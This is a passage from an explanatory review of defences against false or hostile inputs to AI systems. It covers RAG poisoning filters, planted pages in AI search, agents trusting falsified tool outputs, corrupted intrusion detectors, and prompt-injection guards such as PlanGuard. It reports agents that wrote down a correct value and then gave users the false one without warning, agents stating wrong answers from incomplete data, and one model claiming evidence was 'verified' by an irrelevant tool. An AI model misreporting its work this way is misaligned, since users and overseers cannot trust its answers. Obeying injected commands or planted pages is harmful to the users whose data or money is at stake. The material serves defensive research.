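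Tan and colleagues also prove a limit on how far false documents can turn the final vector. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, this limit averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which is loose because vectors with nothing in common are 90 degrees apart. The limit also does not guarantee a correct answer, since "Everest is the highest mountain" and "Fuji is the highest mountain" may have similar vectors. The argument that the chosen group represents the honest documents also relies on the assumption that honest and false documents are separate in the vector space.

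*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each document changes the internal activity of a second neural network. The network processes the question alone, then again with each document. The software subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds the geometric median of what remains. This is the point with the smallest total distance to all the others, so a few outliers have limited influence on it. The software then discards documents far from this point and keeps at most half of the original documents.

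The method comes with a proof that every document it keeps is honest, provided that honest documents are in the majority, cluster together and lie far enough from every false one. The third condition does not hold for every false claim, as Quan and colleagues acknowledge. The proof allows the centre to move by up to

$$\eta_c = \frac{k}{k-2k'}\,\Delta_E$$

where $\Delta_E$ is the largest distance between two honest documents. With one false document in ten, the factor in front of $\Delta_E$ is 1.25, but with four it is 5, so the guarantee weakens well before false documents become a majority.

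In tests across three datasets, three language models and three attacks, RAGSentinel gave the attacker's answer to at most 11% of questions when one of the ten retrieved documents was false. When four of the ten were false, it gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one, even though false documents were still a minority. Filtering also lowered accuracy when there was no attack, from 86% to 72% for Llama-3.1-8B on the MS-MARCO question dataset.

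### The model's own knowledge as a reference

A language model can also check documents against its parametric knowledge, which it learned in training, even when the documents all agree on something false. *Astute RAG* (2024) introduced a method that does this. As *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) explains, the model writes passages from this knowledge before it sees any documents. It combines these with the retrieved passages, labels each by origin, and groups those that agree. It then answers from each group and chooses the answer that seems most reliable.

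When the model's memory and the documents led to different answers, Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80% of cases. When almost none of the retrieved passages were relevant, Astute RAG was the only RAG method tested that did at least as well as the model answering without documents.

Memory is much less useful for recent events. In Shen and colleagues' tests without an attack, Astute RAG and ordinary RAG both scored 56.2% on Natural Questions with Mistral-7B. On the news questions, Astute RAG scored 43% and ordinary RAG scored 64%. With 50 documents, the scores were 26% and 67%. Outdated knowledge is a likely reason, since a model trained before an office changed hands may reject an accurate report about the new holder. Llama3.2-3B showed no such loss.

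A model's memory is also not fully independent of the web, because the model learned from web pages. Under the effective-number formula for correlated sources, its memory adds little evidence if the model absorbed the same error that the retrieved pages contain.

A model that can answer a question correctly on its own may still answer it wrongly when given a false document. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, turned exam questions in 57 subjects into reference documents, then had a language model write corrupted versions. With correct documents, all five models they tested scored at least 98.6%. When the documents presented a wrong answer as fact, Qwen3-32B scored about 30%, compared with 83% when it had no documents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 75% with the same kind of false documents and 79% with none.

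In another test, the documents contained contradictions at three levels of severity.

| Model | No documents | Subtle | Moderate | Obvious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 89.1% | 88.4% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 67.1% | 59.7% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 55.7% | 41.1% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 44.9% | 35.7% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 38.0% | 23.1% | 33.9% |

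For four of the five models, moderate contradictions did more harm than obvious ones. A moderate contradiction may be clear enough to change the answer but not clear enough to make the model disregard the document. However, a language model assigned the severity levels and no human checked them, so the pattern may partly reflect how it wrote the documents. Some of the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

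The design gave each question only one document at each level of each type of corruption, so the models had little to compare, and their memory was the main evidence against a corrupted document. In a separate test that mixed all the versions, about 79% of the retrieved text came from corrupted documents, but the models scored 75% to 95%. Half of the corrupted versions contained only typing errors in numbers or irrelevant filler, so false answers made up a smaller share of the text than 79%. Still, some accurate evidence helped most models considerably.

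Contradictions can also waste computing time. In *CODE*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) planted documents with contradictions. These made reasoning models generate 5 to 25 times as much text before answering, without making the answers less accurate.

### Whether most documents are honest

All the methods that compare documents work only if most of the documents that answer the question are honest. Xiang and colleagues think this is realistic for web search, since an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. Shen and colleagues add that search engine companies have spent more than two decades fighting attempts to manipulate rankings.

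But few search results may contain the answer. Shen and colleagues found the exact answer in only 26% of the documents retrieved for the news questions, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for a trivia dataset. These figures miss answers that are worded differently, but they suggest that often only two or three of ten results are useful. Three false pages could then outnumber the useful ones while making up less than a third of the list.

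To test attacks with several false documents, the team replaced the irrelevant results with rephrased copies of relevant ones. With four of ten documents corrupted, ReliabilityRAG had an accuracy of about 52% on the news questions, compared with 26% for RobustRAG. Real search results would usually contain fewer correct answers, so both methods would probably do worse.

An attacker can also write pages to match a question. In tests reported in *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), the attacker added ten ordinary-looking documents for each target question to a database of 100,000. These documents took all ten places in the results, and the model repeated the false claim for 88% of the questions. A contradiction graph would not reveal the attack, since the ten documents agree. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) notes that when three of the top five passages are false and coordinated,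 majority and independent-set rules may select the false side.

Close agreement could be a warning sign. *GuardRAG* (2026) examined 900 cases with several planted documents and found that in 896 of them, the planted documents were closer to one another than to the honest ones. The method therefore removes suspiciously tight clusters, treating ten similar pages as roughly one source. However, honest news sites often publish the same agency report, and attackers can vary their wording. It matters whether the pages have separate origins, but that may not be clear from their text.

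### Planted pages in AI search

In real cases, attackers often need no majority because they choose subjects nobody else has written about. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a BBC journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a page about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, ranking himself first. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the claim, while Claude did not. Comparing pages would not have exposed it, because no genuine page ranked journalists by hot dogs eaten. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, the BBC found similar tactics used for medical supplements and retirement finance, where a biased page can do much more damage.

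A larger experiment supports this explanation. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes how researchers invented a concept and posted about it on public websites. Eight of ten AI search platforms cited the posts within seven days. But Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that posts on other topics mostly failed to get similar results. Existing pages on those topics probably offered some protection, if only by ranking higher. The researchers also paid a company that places content for AI search, and one platform cited the company's page within an hour.

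Mass-produced pages can make sources appear to agree. According to lilyraynyc, in *The AI Slop Loop*, AI search treats a claim as fact if enough pages repeat it, even if no one has verified it. In January 2026, the same writer published an AI-generated article about a Google search update that never happened, to see whether AI Overviews would repeat it, and was alarmed by the results. Comparing the article with copies would only have made the claim look stronger. Google's own announcements would have been a better reference. The update's absence from a complete official list would be evidence against the claim, just as a sensor view of bare road is evidence against a reported obstacle. Its absence from an ordinary page would show little, because that page is like ground the car's sensors cannot see.

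Some false pages do harm without contradicting any honest page. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025) reports that scammers got Google's and OpenAI's systems to display fake customer-service numbers, and users lost money as a result. A company can have several genuine numbers, so a language-inference model might not flag a fake one as contradicting the others. The software would have to check whether the company's own website lists the number.

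The same is true of online shops. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a test with about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it. Smaller brands seemed most affected, perhaps because fewer legitimate pages mention them.

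Chatbots do better with falsehoods that many people have already examined. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although AI summaries above search results did worse. Such stories often have published rebuttals, which comparing retrieved documents can turn up.

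### Questions with only one source

When only one document answers a question, ReliabilityRAG has no pairs to test and keeps that document. RobustRAG cannot offer a guarantee in this case, because one malicious document could replace the only useful one. Similarly, a car cannot use its own sensors to check a roadside report about a crossing hidden from them.

When two documents conflict, ReliabilityRAG keeps the one with the higher rank. This is reasonable if rank reflects reliability, but an attacker who gets a document to the top of the list benefits from the rule.

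A system can still check details that should have left evidence elsewhere. The hot dog article cited a 2026 championship in South Dakota, which would normally have a website, a venue or some local news coverage. Finding none of these doesn't prove that the event was invented, but it is a reason for doubt. The system can also name its source, as in "One personal website ranks him first," which is accurate even if the ranking is false.

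How much confirmation a system should require depends on how much harm a mistake could do, as it does for a car deciding whether to brake. Believing a false hot dog ranking does a user little harm, but calling a false phone number for a bank may do a lot. When asked for a bank's number, the system should look for the bank's own page and give no number if it cannot find one.

Requiring a second source for everything would suppress true information about new or obscure subjects. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, published by the search marketing software company Ahrefs, describes a test with an invented brand that had its own website. Perplexity confused the brand with the phone maker Xiaomi and failed about 40% of the questions. Claude ignored the website and answered that the brand did not exist, while Gemini often refused to treat the brand as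 real because it did not appear in the search results. Both were right about this brand, but search results for a real company in its first weeks would look much the same.

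## Checking tool outputs against independent evidence

A web search usually returns several pages, which software can compare with one another. A calculator or database usually returns one answer, so an agent needs more evidence to check it. The agent can often get that evidence, for example by redoing a sum or reading the original file. But in experiments with false tool outputs, agents often accept the output without checking it, and sometimes pass it on even after detecting a problem.

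### How often agents accept false outputs

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models three tasks, each with a different tool, and altered what the tools returned:

- **Web search**, for 418 factual questions. A language model rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer. For a question about the current German chancellor, for example, the results named Olaf Scholz, who had already left office.
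- **A sub-agent**, which is a second language model that does part of the task. Here it summarised documents, and the team replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one.
- **A code executor**, which runs programs that the model writes, for 300 arithmetic problems. The team multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

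The adoption rate is how often the false content appeared in the model's final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate among items that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

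Some of this trust is reasonable, because a model's memory may be out of date. But the override rate was 53.9% even for facts that never change. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after receiving the altered results.

The arithmetic errors are harder to excuse, because the four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems without the tool. They then accepted false outputs on 49% to 60% of the problems they had solved.

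The models did reject many absurd outputs. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as the number 11 instead of the German chancellor's name, adoption fell to 12.6%. In arithmetic, adoption was 56.3% when the false result had the right sign and 14.7% when it had the wrong sign. The lowest level of V2X check likewise catches only implausible values.

Four more capable models, since overtaken by newer ones, did somewhat better on a subset of 90 search questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted 49% to 59% of the false answers, with override rates of 33% to 40%. The sample is too small to rank them. Across the main tests, larger models usually adopted fewer false outputs, but not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found the opposite for agents that used a graph neural network, a model that classifies items partly by the links between them.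 Stronger language models adopted the network's output more completely.

Errors also add up when a task needs several tools. In Yang and colleagues' tests with six models, agents had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. The agents were right over 98% of the time when the tools returned correct outputs, but only 20% to 26% of the time when both returned false ones.

### Doubts that do not reach the user

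The team also read the reasoning of models that had given a false answer. Two Qwen models mentioned some conflict in 88% and 96% of these arithmetic cases, but those figures include complaints about rounding or formatting. The stronger evidence is that the models wrote down the correct value in 73% and 64% of cases, then gave the user the false one.

Only 4.2% of the false answers in search and arithmetic came with a warning that the tool's output might be wrong. One model, Muse Glimmer, produced about two-thirds of those warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

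Simple classifiers that read the internal activity of three models could tell correct tool outputs from false ones almost perfectly, even though the models had accepted both. The models therefore contained information that could have exposed the errors. When the team strengthened this signal, the models generally adopted the tool's outputs less often, but strengthening it a lot also made them less accurate when the tool was right.

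Six models adopted 40.2% of the false results from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user stated the same numbers in the prompt. The two conditions also differed in access to the tool, so the models may have done the arithmetic themselves when the user stated the number.

### Prompts that ask for a check

Yang and colleagues then added one instruction to the prompts of six models. "Compare" meant comparing the tool's output with the model's own knowledge and the task's requirements. "Verify" meant running one different check if the model noticed a conflict, and "disclose" meant reporting the conflict to the user.

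| Prompt | Search: false answers adopted | Search: accuracy with correct results | Sub-agent: false claims adopted | Sub-agent: accuracy with correct summaries | Code: false results adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 68.1% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 69.9% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.0% | 66.4% | 38.6% |

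The compare prompt reduced adoption of false information most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made models reject some correct information. The verify prompt mostly avoided this problem. When the code executor's outputs were correct, accuracy stayed close to 100% with every prompt.

The experiment's design prevented a second search from giving the model independent evidence, because the software also rewrote the results of follow-up searches to support the same false answer. In arithmetic, the software altered every number that the executor printed, so a simple test, such as printing the number 1, would have exposed the fault by showing a different number.

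Other remedies also had small effects. Labelling search results as low-reliability and telling models to consider the label reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%. Further training on examples of resisting false results lowered it by less than five points at best, and some training methods raised it.

### When a tool is worse than no tool

An agent that cannot recognise a tool's false outputs might do better without the tool. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blindly Trust It* by running the same agent with correct results, with misleading results and with no results.

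| Task and model | Correct results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Multi-step questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Word problems with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 52 | 14 |

The scores for multi-step questions measure how closely the wording of an answer matches the correct answer, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. In every row, scores were lower with misleading results than with no results.

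The search figures measure more than belief in false claims. The misleading results were passages from the wrong pages, and GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its eight permitted steps, so it often seems to have kept searching until it reached the limit. The calculator test comes closer to simulating a believable false output, because it shifted whole-number results by only about 10%.

Agents recovered well when the problem was temporary. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen scored 39.1, compared with its normal 44.8.

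The team also tried a simple check in which software ran each query twice and showed the agent the result only if the two results were similar enough. The check let no misleading results through in the runs the team examined, but Qwen's score rose by at most 5.9 points and Llama-3.1-8B's fell by up to 4.8.

One reason is that when the check rejects a search result, the agent must rely on what it already knows. Without any search results, Qwen scored 22.3 and Llama scored 2.9. The check helped Qwen mainly on questions it could answer from memory.

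The check also discarded much of the correct evidence. When half of the results were misleading, two independent copies would both be correct only a quarter of the time, and the software accepted 23%. The check also relied on misleading copies differing from each other. The faulty calculator gave the same wrong answer whenever the agent repeated an expression, so its errors would have passed the check.

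### Required and optional checks

*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) compares checks that an agent must carry out with checks that it may choose to use. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 attempted the same 31 mathematical problems, with at most one tool result per attempt replaced by a plausible false one.

| Policy | Haiku: correct despite a false result | Sonnet: correct despite a false result | Attempts with any check, both models |
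|---|---|---|---|
| No added check | 72.4% | 81.5% | not reported |
| Required second look at its own work | 100% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 79.3% | 80.0% | 68.5% |
| Optional check by a different calculation | 79.3% | 84.6% | 74.5% |

The last column includes checks the models made in their own way, such as repeating a calculation. The models called the optional reviewer in only 7 of 54 attempts and the optional calculation check in 19 of 55. They got the right answer in 25 of those 26 attempts. When they had either option but made no check of any kind, they were right in 12 of 31. These figures may overstate how much the optional tools help, because a model may call them mainly when an error is easy to spot.

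The required second look made each model wrongly distrust one correct output in 31 problems, or 3.2%. The optional checks caused no such mistakes. With so few problems, the true rate for the required look could be between almost zero and about 17%. At a rate of 3.2%, if one tool output in 1,000 is wrong, an agent would wrongly distrust about 32 correct outputs for every real error. In these tests the mistakes did not reduce accuracy, since the models could easily recalculate. They would matter more if the agent had to pay for another database query or ask a person.

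The perfect scores also depended on the false result appearing only once. In 11 of the 55 attempts with a required second look, the model repeated the same call and received the correct value. The problems were also easy enough to solve without a tool. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tested data-analysis agents and found that an ordinary second attempt worked well against a single false output. When the tool kept returning false outputs, agents still adopted wrong answers after checking.

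A check can also test the wrong property. In one *AgentAbstain* (2026) case, Gemini 3 Flash faced conflicting evidence about times and places. It called a tool named "verify_wellness_evidence", which does not assess whether the locations are plausible, and concluded that the timestamps were "verified" and "in full alignment".

### Incomplete data that passes a check

Even a required check can fail if it uses only the suspect data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, introduced faults into the files, databases and web services that four agents used. When a tool denied access to a file, the agents usually reported that they could not finish the task. When a tool returned only part of the data without an error message, they stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. One agent received half the rows of a table, added them up and reported total revenue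 of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

The team added a monitor that checked whether the values in an answer appeared in the tool outputs or followed from them. Ordinary code did most of this final check, and a second language model checked for other mistakes. Across all types of fault, the monitor reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. With incomplete data, the rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It did not fall when the team removed the language model's part of the final check.

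Recalculating the revenue from the same rows gives $32,000 again, so the answer passes. The monitor would need evidence from outside the faulty output, such as a separate record of how many rows the table contains.

### Four intrusion detectors and a nearest-neighbour check

The closest test of the vehicle's method uses network traffic. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) presents Conflict-Aware Evidence Verification (CAV), which checks the conclusions of several security tools against raw traffic data that the tools cannot alter.

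The task is to classify network flows, which are records of communication between computers, as normal traffic or one of five types of attack. A model can check the height of Everest from memory, but it has no prior information about an individual flow, so it has to rely on four detectors. Two are machine-learning classifiers that are almost perfect on this dataset. A third follows simple rules and is 99.3% accurate. The fourth reports only "normal" or "anomalous" and is 81.3% accurate.

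In the tests, one, two or three detectors were corrupted and gave the same wrong label. They reported attacks as normal traffic and normal traffic as a randomly chosen attack. CAV then works as follows:

1. It counts how many of the $D$ detectors support each traffic type $y$:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_d \kappa_d(y)$$

Here $\kappa_d(y)$ is 1 if detector $d$'s output fits type $y$ and 0 if it does not. "Anomalous" fits every type of attack.

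2. It calculates the conflict, $C = 1 - \max_y s(y)$. This is 0 if all four detectors agree, 0.25 if three agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two types.

3. It compares the raw features of flow $x$ with known examples $\mathcal{X}_y$ of each type:

$$T(x,y) = \frac{\min_{y' \neq y}\text{dist}(x,\mathcal{X}_{y'})}{\text{dist}(x,\mathcal{X}_y)}$$

A value above 1 means that the flow is closer to known examples of $y$ than to those of any other type.

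4. It accepts the result of the vote if $C$ is at most 0.25 and the nearest-neighbour check favours the same type. Otherwise it investigates further.

The investigation can use either a fixed rule or a language model. The rule selects whichever of the two leading candidates has the higher $T$, or gives no verdict if neither has a $T$ above 1. The language model receives the detectors' outputs, the conflict and the result of the nearest-neighbour check, then decides.

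Suppose two corrupted detectors report a flood attack as normal traffic and the other two report it correctly. The conflict is 0.5, so CAV investigates. Suppose also that the flow lies 2 units from the nearest known flood attack and 6 units from the nearest example of any other type, which is normal traffic. Then $T$ is 3 for the attack and 0.33 for normal traffic, so the rule classifies the flow as a flood attack.

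If three detectors are corrupted, the conflict falls to 0.25, which is too low to trigger an investigation. CAV still investigates, but only because the nearest-neighbour check gives a different result from the vote. The conflict measure is therefore least useful when most of the detectors are wrong.

The vote counts all detectors equally, whatever confidence they report, because an attacker who controls a detector can also choose the confidence it reports. With one corrupted detector, the equal vote was right only 71% of the time, compared with 99% for a vote weighted by confidence. With three corrupted detectors, both were always wrong.

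### Results with one, two and three corrupted detectors

The table shows the share of correct verdicts when the same detectors stayed corrupted over a block of flows. Refusals to decide count as errors.

| Method | One corrupted | Two corrupted | Three corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without CAV | 72% | 29% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B without CAV | 50% | 16% | 0% |
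| CAV with the fixed rule | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| CAV with Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 91% | 87% |
| CAV with Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 90% | 84% |
| Weighted vote with nearest neighbour as a fifth voter | 100% | 86% | 53% |
| Nearest neighbour alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Majority vote did poorly even when only one of the four detectors was corrupted, probably because the weakest of the other three was often wrong, which tied the vote. A vote among four sources can identify one false source only if the other three are right.

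The unaided models usually failed by refusing to decide. With one corrupted detector, they adopted its label in at most 2% of cases. On 300 flows where uncorrupted detectors disagreed, Llama refused to decide in 63% of cases, although a fixed rule could resolve at least 99% of them. With three corrupted detectors, the models adopted the false label for about 40% to 50% of flows. Their explanations mostly cited the number of tools that agreed, which the attacker controlled.

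CAV improved on the unaided models in every test with corrupted detectors. A language model was less accurate than the fixed rule with two corrupted detectors and slightly more accurate with three. Some of its errors came from misreading the nearest-neighbour check. In all 100 cases where a model using CAV adopted a false label, the check had pointed to the correct type, but in 91 of them the model cited the check as support for the wrong type.

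An earlier version of CAV also estimated each detector's reliability from how often the detectors agreed. When two detectors were corrupted in the same way, this method rated them almost perfectly reliable and often removed the correct type from the candidates. Dropping the reliability weights raised the rule's accuracy from 77% to 100% in that test. False consensus similarly raises the trust scores of colluding vehicles.

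### How much the reference contributed

The nearest-neighbour check alone was right in every test. With three corrupted detectors, a system that ignored all the detectors would have beaten all three versions of CAV in the table. The fixed rule also made the same decisions at every conflict threshold tested from 0 to 0.5. CAV's accuracy therefore came mainly from its excellent reference, and the experiment gives little evidence that measuring conflict adds anything.

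The reference probably performed better on this dataset than it would on real traffic. The data was generated in a laboratory in 2017, and each type of attack took place on a single day. Zhang divided the flows at random, so the known examples could include flows from the same attack as the flow being tested. Real traffic would contain new attacks that resemble none of the examples.

To test a weaker reference, Zhang mislabelled 5% to 30% of the known examples, which lowered the accuracy of nearest neighbour alone to between 90% and 59%. When no more than one detector was corrupted, CAV was about as inaccurate as its reference, and it sometimes rejected a correct verdict that all four detectors shared. Using nearest neighbour as a fifth voter instead kept accuracy at 98% or more, because the detectors could outvote it.

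With two corrupted detectors, CAV did better than the five-way vote at every level of noise. With three corrupted, CAV with a language model scored from 81% down to 52%, depending on the noise, and the five-way vote scored from 27% down to 7%.

The better design therefore depends on how often most of the detectors fail together. At the lowest noise level, CAV loses about 8 percentage points when all the detectors work and gains about 54 when three are corrupted. If only these two situations occurred, CAV would be better overall when the second made up more than about 13% of cases. A security team that expects such failures to be rare would do better with the five-way vote, unless it considers them much more harmful.

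A vehicle accepts the same trade-off when it gives its own sensors the final say over roadside messages.

The tests left out the hardest attacks, because the attacker did not adapt to CAV and could change only what the detectors reported. An attacker who changed the traffic itself could fool the nearest-neighbour check and three of the detectors at once, since all four use the same raw features. The altered traffic cone exploited a similar weakness shared by cameras and lidar. The language models tested had only 3 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones might use the evidence better.

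### Checking whether an action took effect

Agents also use tools to take actions, such as sending a message or updating a record. If the connection fails after the agent sends the request, the agent may receive an error even though the action succeeded. If the agent tries again, it could send the message twice.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, propose checking the result of the action before trying again. After an unclear response, the software reads the affected record or system:

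- If the intended change is there, it reports success and does not repeat the action.
- If the change is missing, it tries again. Each request carries an identifying key, so a server that supports such keys can recognise a repeat and ignore it.
- If the state is unclear, it waits and checks again while it has attempts left.

The third case matters because a database may take time to show a change. The absence of a record proves nothing until the software can read the current state, just as a vehicle's failure to detect a hidden pedestrian crossing proves nothing.

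The team tested this in a simulator with two office tasks, running each method 25 times per setting. In the first task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message. In the second, it had to record an invoice.

| Task, with frequent faults | Runs with a duplicate action: immediate retry | Runs with a duplicate action: check first | Task success: immediate retry | Task success: check first |
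|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record an invoice | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

Although the success rates were 100%, one run in five still contained a duplicate action. The agent that retried immediately also had instructions not to use identifying keys, so the keys may account for part of the improvement.

A separate test on the customer task compared agents with and without the check. Agents that retried immediately succeeded in about 58% of runs and duplicated actions in about 42%. Agents that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% and duplicated actions in 20%. The full method, which checked first and retried if necessary, succeeded in about 72% and duplicated actions in about 28%. Retrying can fix a real failure, but it can also duplicate an action or introduce a new fault.

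The check also needs a precise definition of success. An invoice record may exist but contain the wrong amount, so the software must check the amount too. The team wrote a definition by hand for each task and would need a new one for every other action an agent can take. Even with a good definition, software that reads an outdated copy of the database may repeat an action that has already succeeded.

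## Inputs with no measurable fact behind them

The checks that worked best on tool outputs compared them with something definite, such as raw network traffic or the current state of a customer record. Many inputs to AI systems have no such counterpart. An agent may read a product recommendation, which is partly a matter of taste, or a hidden command, which isn't a claim.

### What the vehicle's check relies on

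When a car compares a pedestrian's reported position with its own radar reading, four conditions usually hold. Both sources measure the same quantity in the same units. Engineers know roughly how large the noise is. The pedestrian moves continuously, so the last position helps predict the next one. Forging the car's own readings is harder for an attacker than sending another false message. The table applies these conditions to the pedestrian and to two kinds of text that an AI system might retrieve.

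| Condition | Pedestrian's position | Company's current chief executive | Product recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same quantity and units | Holds: metres on a shared map | Weakens: software can match names but not measure how far apart they are | Fails: reviewers use different standards |
| Noise of known size | Holds for normal sensor errors | Weakens: a source has an error rate, but its errors have no size | Fails: honest reviewers can disagree completely |
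| Continuous change | Holds over a fraction of a second | Fails: the name can change overnight | Fails: there is no state to track |
| Second source costs more to forge | Holds if one attack cannot reach both | Depends on the source: an official filing is hard to forge, a web page is easy | Weakens: fake reviews are cheap |

If one page names Maria Silva as chief executive and another names Tom Becker, the disagreement has no measurable size. One page may also describe a subsidiary or date from last year, so both names could be correct. Software therefore has to decide whether two statements conflict before it can compare them, as it does when building the contradiction graphs for retrieved documents.

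A threshold also limits the damage from a false position that goes undetected. A false vehicle position must be within 2 m of something the car has detected to pass the FuSeCar check, whereas a false name that passes a check is completely wrong.

Old information is harder to use as a reference when facts change abruptly. Suppose chief executives stay for six years on average and are equally likely to leave at any time. About 15% of the names a model learned a year ago would be out of date. A document that contradicts the model's memory may be false or may report a real change, and no threshold can separate the two. A pedestrian who seems to jump 10 m in a twentieth of a second is much easier to judge, because people cannot move that fast.

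A number in the text isn't enough to meet all four conditions. An electricity bill has an amount in euros, and earlier bills suggest a normal range, but a bill for twice last month's amount may be correct.

A product recommendation is the hardest of the three examples. One honest reviewer may recommend cheap headphones and another expensive ones, so disagreement is weak evidence of manipulation. An agent can still check the facts within a recommendation, such as the price, the weight or whether the shop exists, but it can't use them to prove that a product is the best choice without knowing what the user wants.

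### Instructions that act on the checker

An injected instruction fails these conditions more clearly than any recommendation, because an order such as "Forward this email to the following address" is neither true nor false. It can also interfere with the check itself. A Kalman filter receives a false position as a number, which can distort its estimate but cannot change its equations. When a language model checks a text, it receives the text in the same input as its own instructions, so the text may change what the model does.

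*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Programmers solved SQL injection by fixing the structure of a query before inserting the user's data, so the database never treats that data as a command. Natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Adding a second model to screen the text does not remove the problem, because an attacker can inject instructions into that model too.

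Ignoring every outside instruction would make many agents useless. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *No More, No Less* with 89 computer tasks. They moved a necessary detail from each user request into a file or other material that the agent would normally read, and placed a harmless but irrelevant instruction next to it. In one task, the agent had to recover data from a damaged database. The useful text described the damage and gave the total number of records, and the irrelevant instruction was to save the operating system's kernel version to a file.

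GPT-5.5 completed the task in 85% of cases where it had seen the useful detail and could do the original version, but it ignored only 27% of the irrelevant instructions it saw. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the task in 77% of such cases and ignored 94% of the irrelevant instructions it saw. Both models have successors, but the comparison shows that a model can be better at a task and much worse at ignoring irrelevant instructions.

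Defences against prompt injection often suppressed both kinds of text. With GPT-5.4 mini, one defence cut the share of irrelevant instructions the model followed from 65% to 3%, but task completion fell from 36% to 1%. Another defence, Task Shield, cut that share to 7% and kept task completion at 33%, but two other models did not show the same benefit. Task Shield relies on the defended model to judge relevance, so it works only if that model judges well.

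### PlanGuard: comparing the action with the request

A more workable check leaves the text alone and examines what the agent is about to do. The agent's proposed action is a definite fact, and the user's request provides a reference that outside text has not affected. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, describe a system that compares the two:

1. A language model called the planner receives only the user's request and the list of available tools. It lists the actions that the request calls for, each with a tool name and parameters. It never sees web pages, emails or tool outputs, so text injected there cannot alter the list.
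2. The agent works as usual and reads outside content. PlanGuard intercepts each tool call before it runs.
3. If the tool and its parameters exactly match a planned action, PlanGuard allows the call. If the tool is not in the plan, PlanGuard blocks it.
4. If the tool is in the plan but the parameters differ, another language model judges the difference. It receives the request, the plan, the proposed call and the agent's stated reasoning. It should allow a harmless variation, such as "lastweek" instead of "last_week", and block a change of purpose.

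Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a command to forward private notes. The plan includes no tool for sending messages, so PlanGuard blocks the call to forward the notes without having to decide whether the email is malicious. Attribution is also simple, because the user's request always takes priority.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on 1,054 attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark, using the model DeepSeek-V3.2. They told the agent to obey any command in a tool's output, so that the test would measure the defence rather than the model's own resistance to attacks.

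| Measure | Attacks meant to cause direct harm | Attacks meant to steal data |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded without PlanGuard | 56.9% | 88.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded with PlanGuard | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms with exact matching only | 27.0% | 38.0% |
| False alarms with the intent check added | 1.0% | 3.3% |

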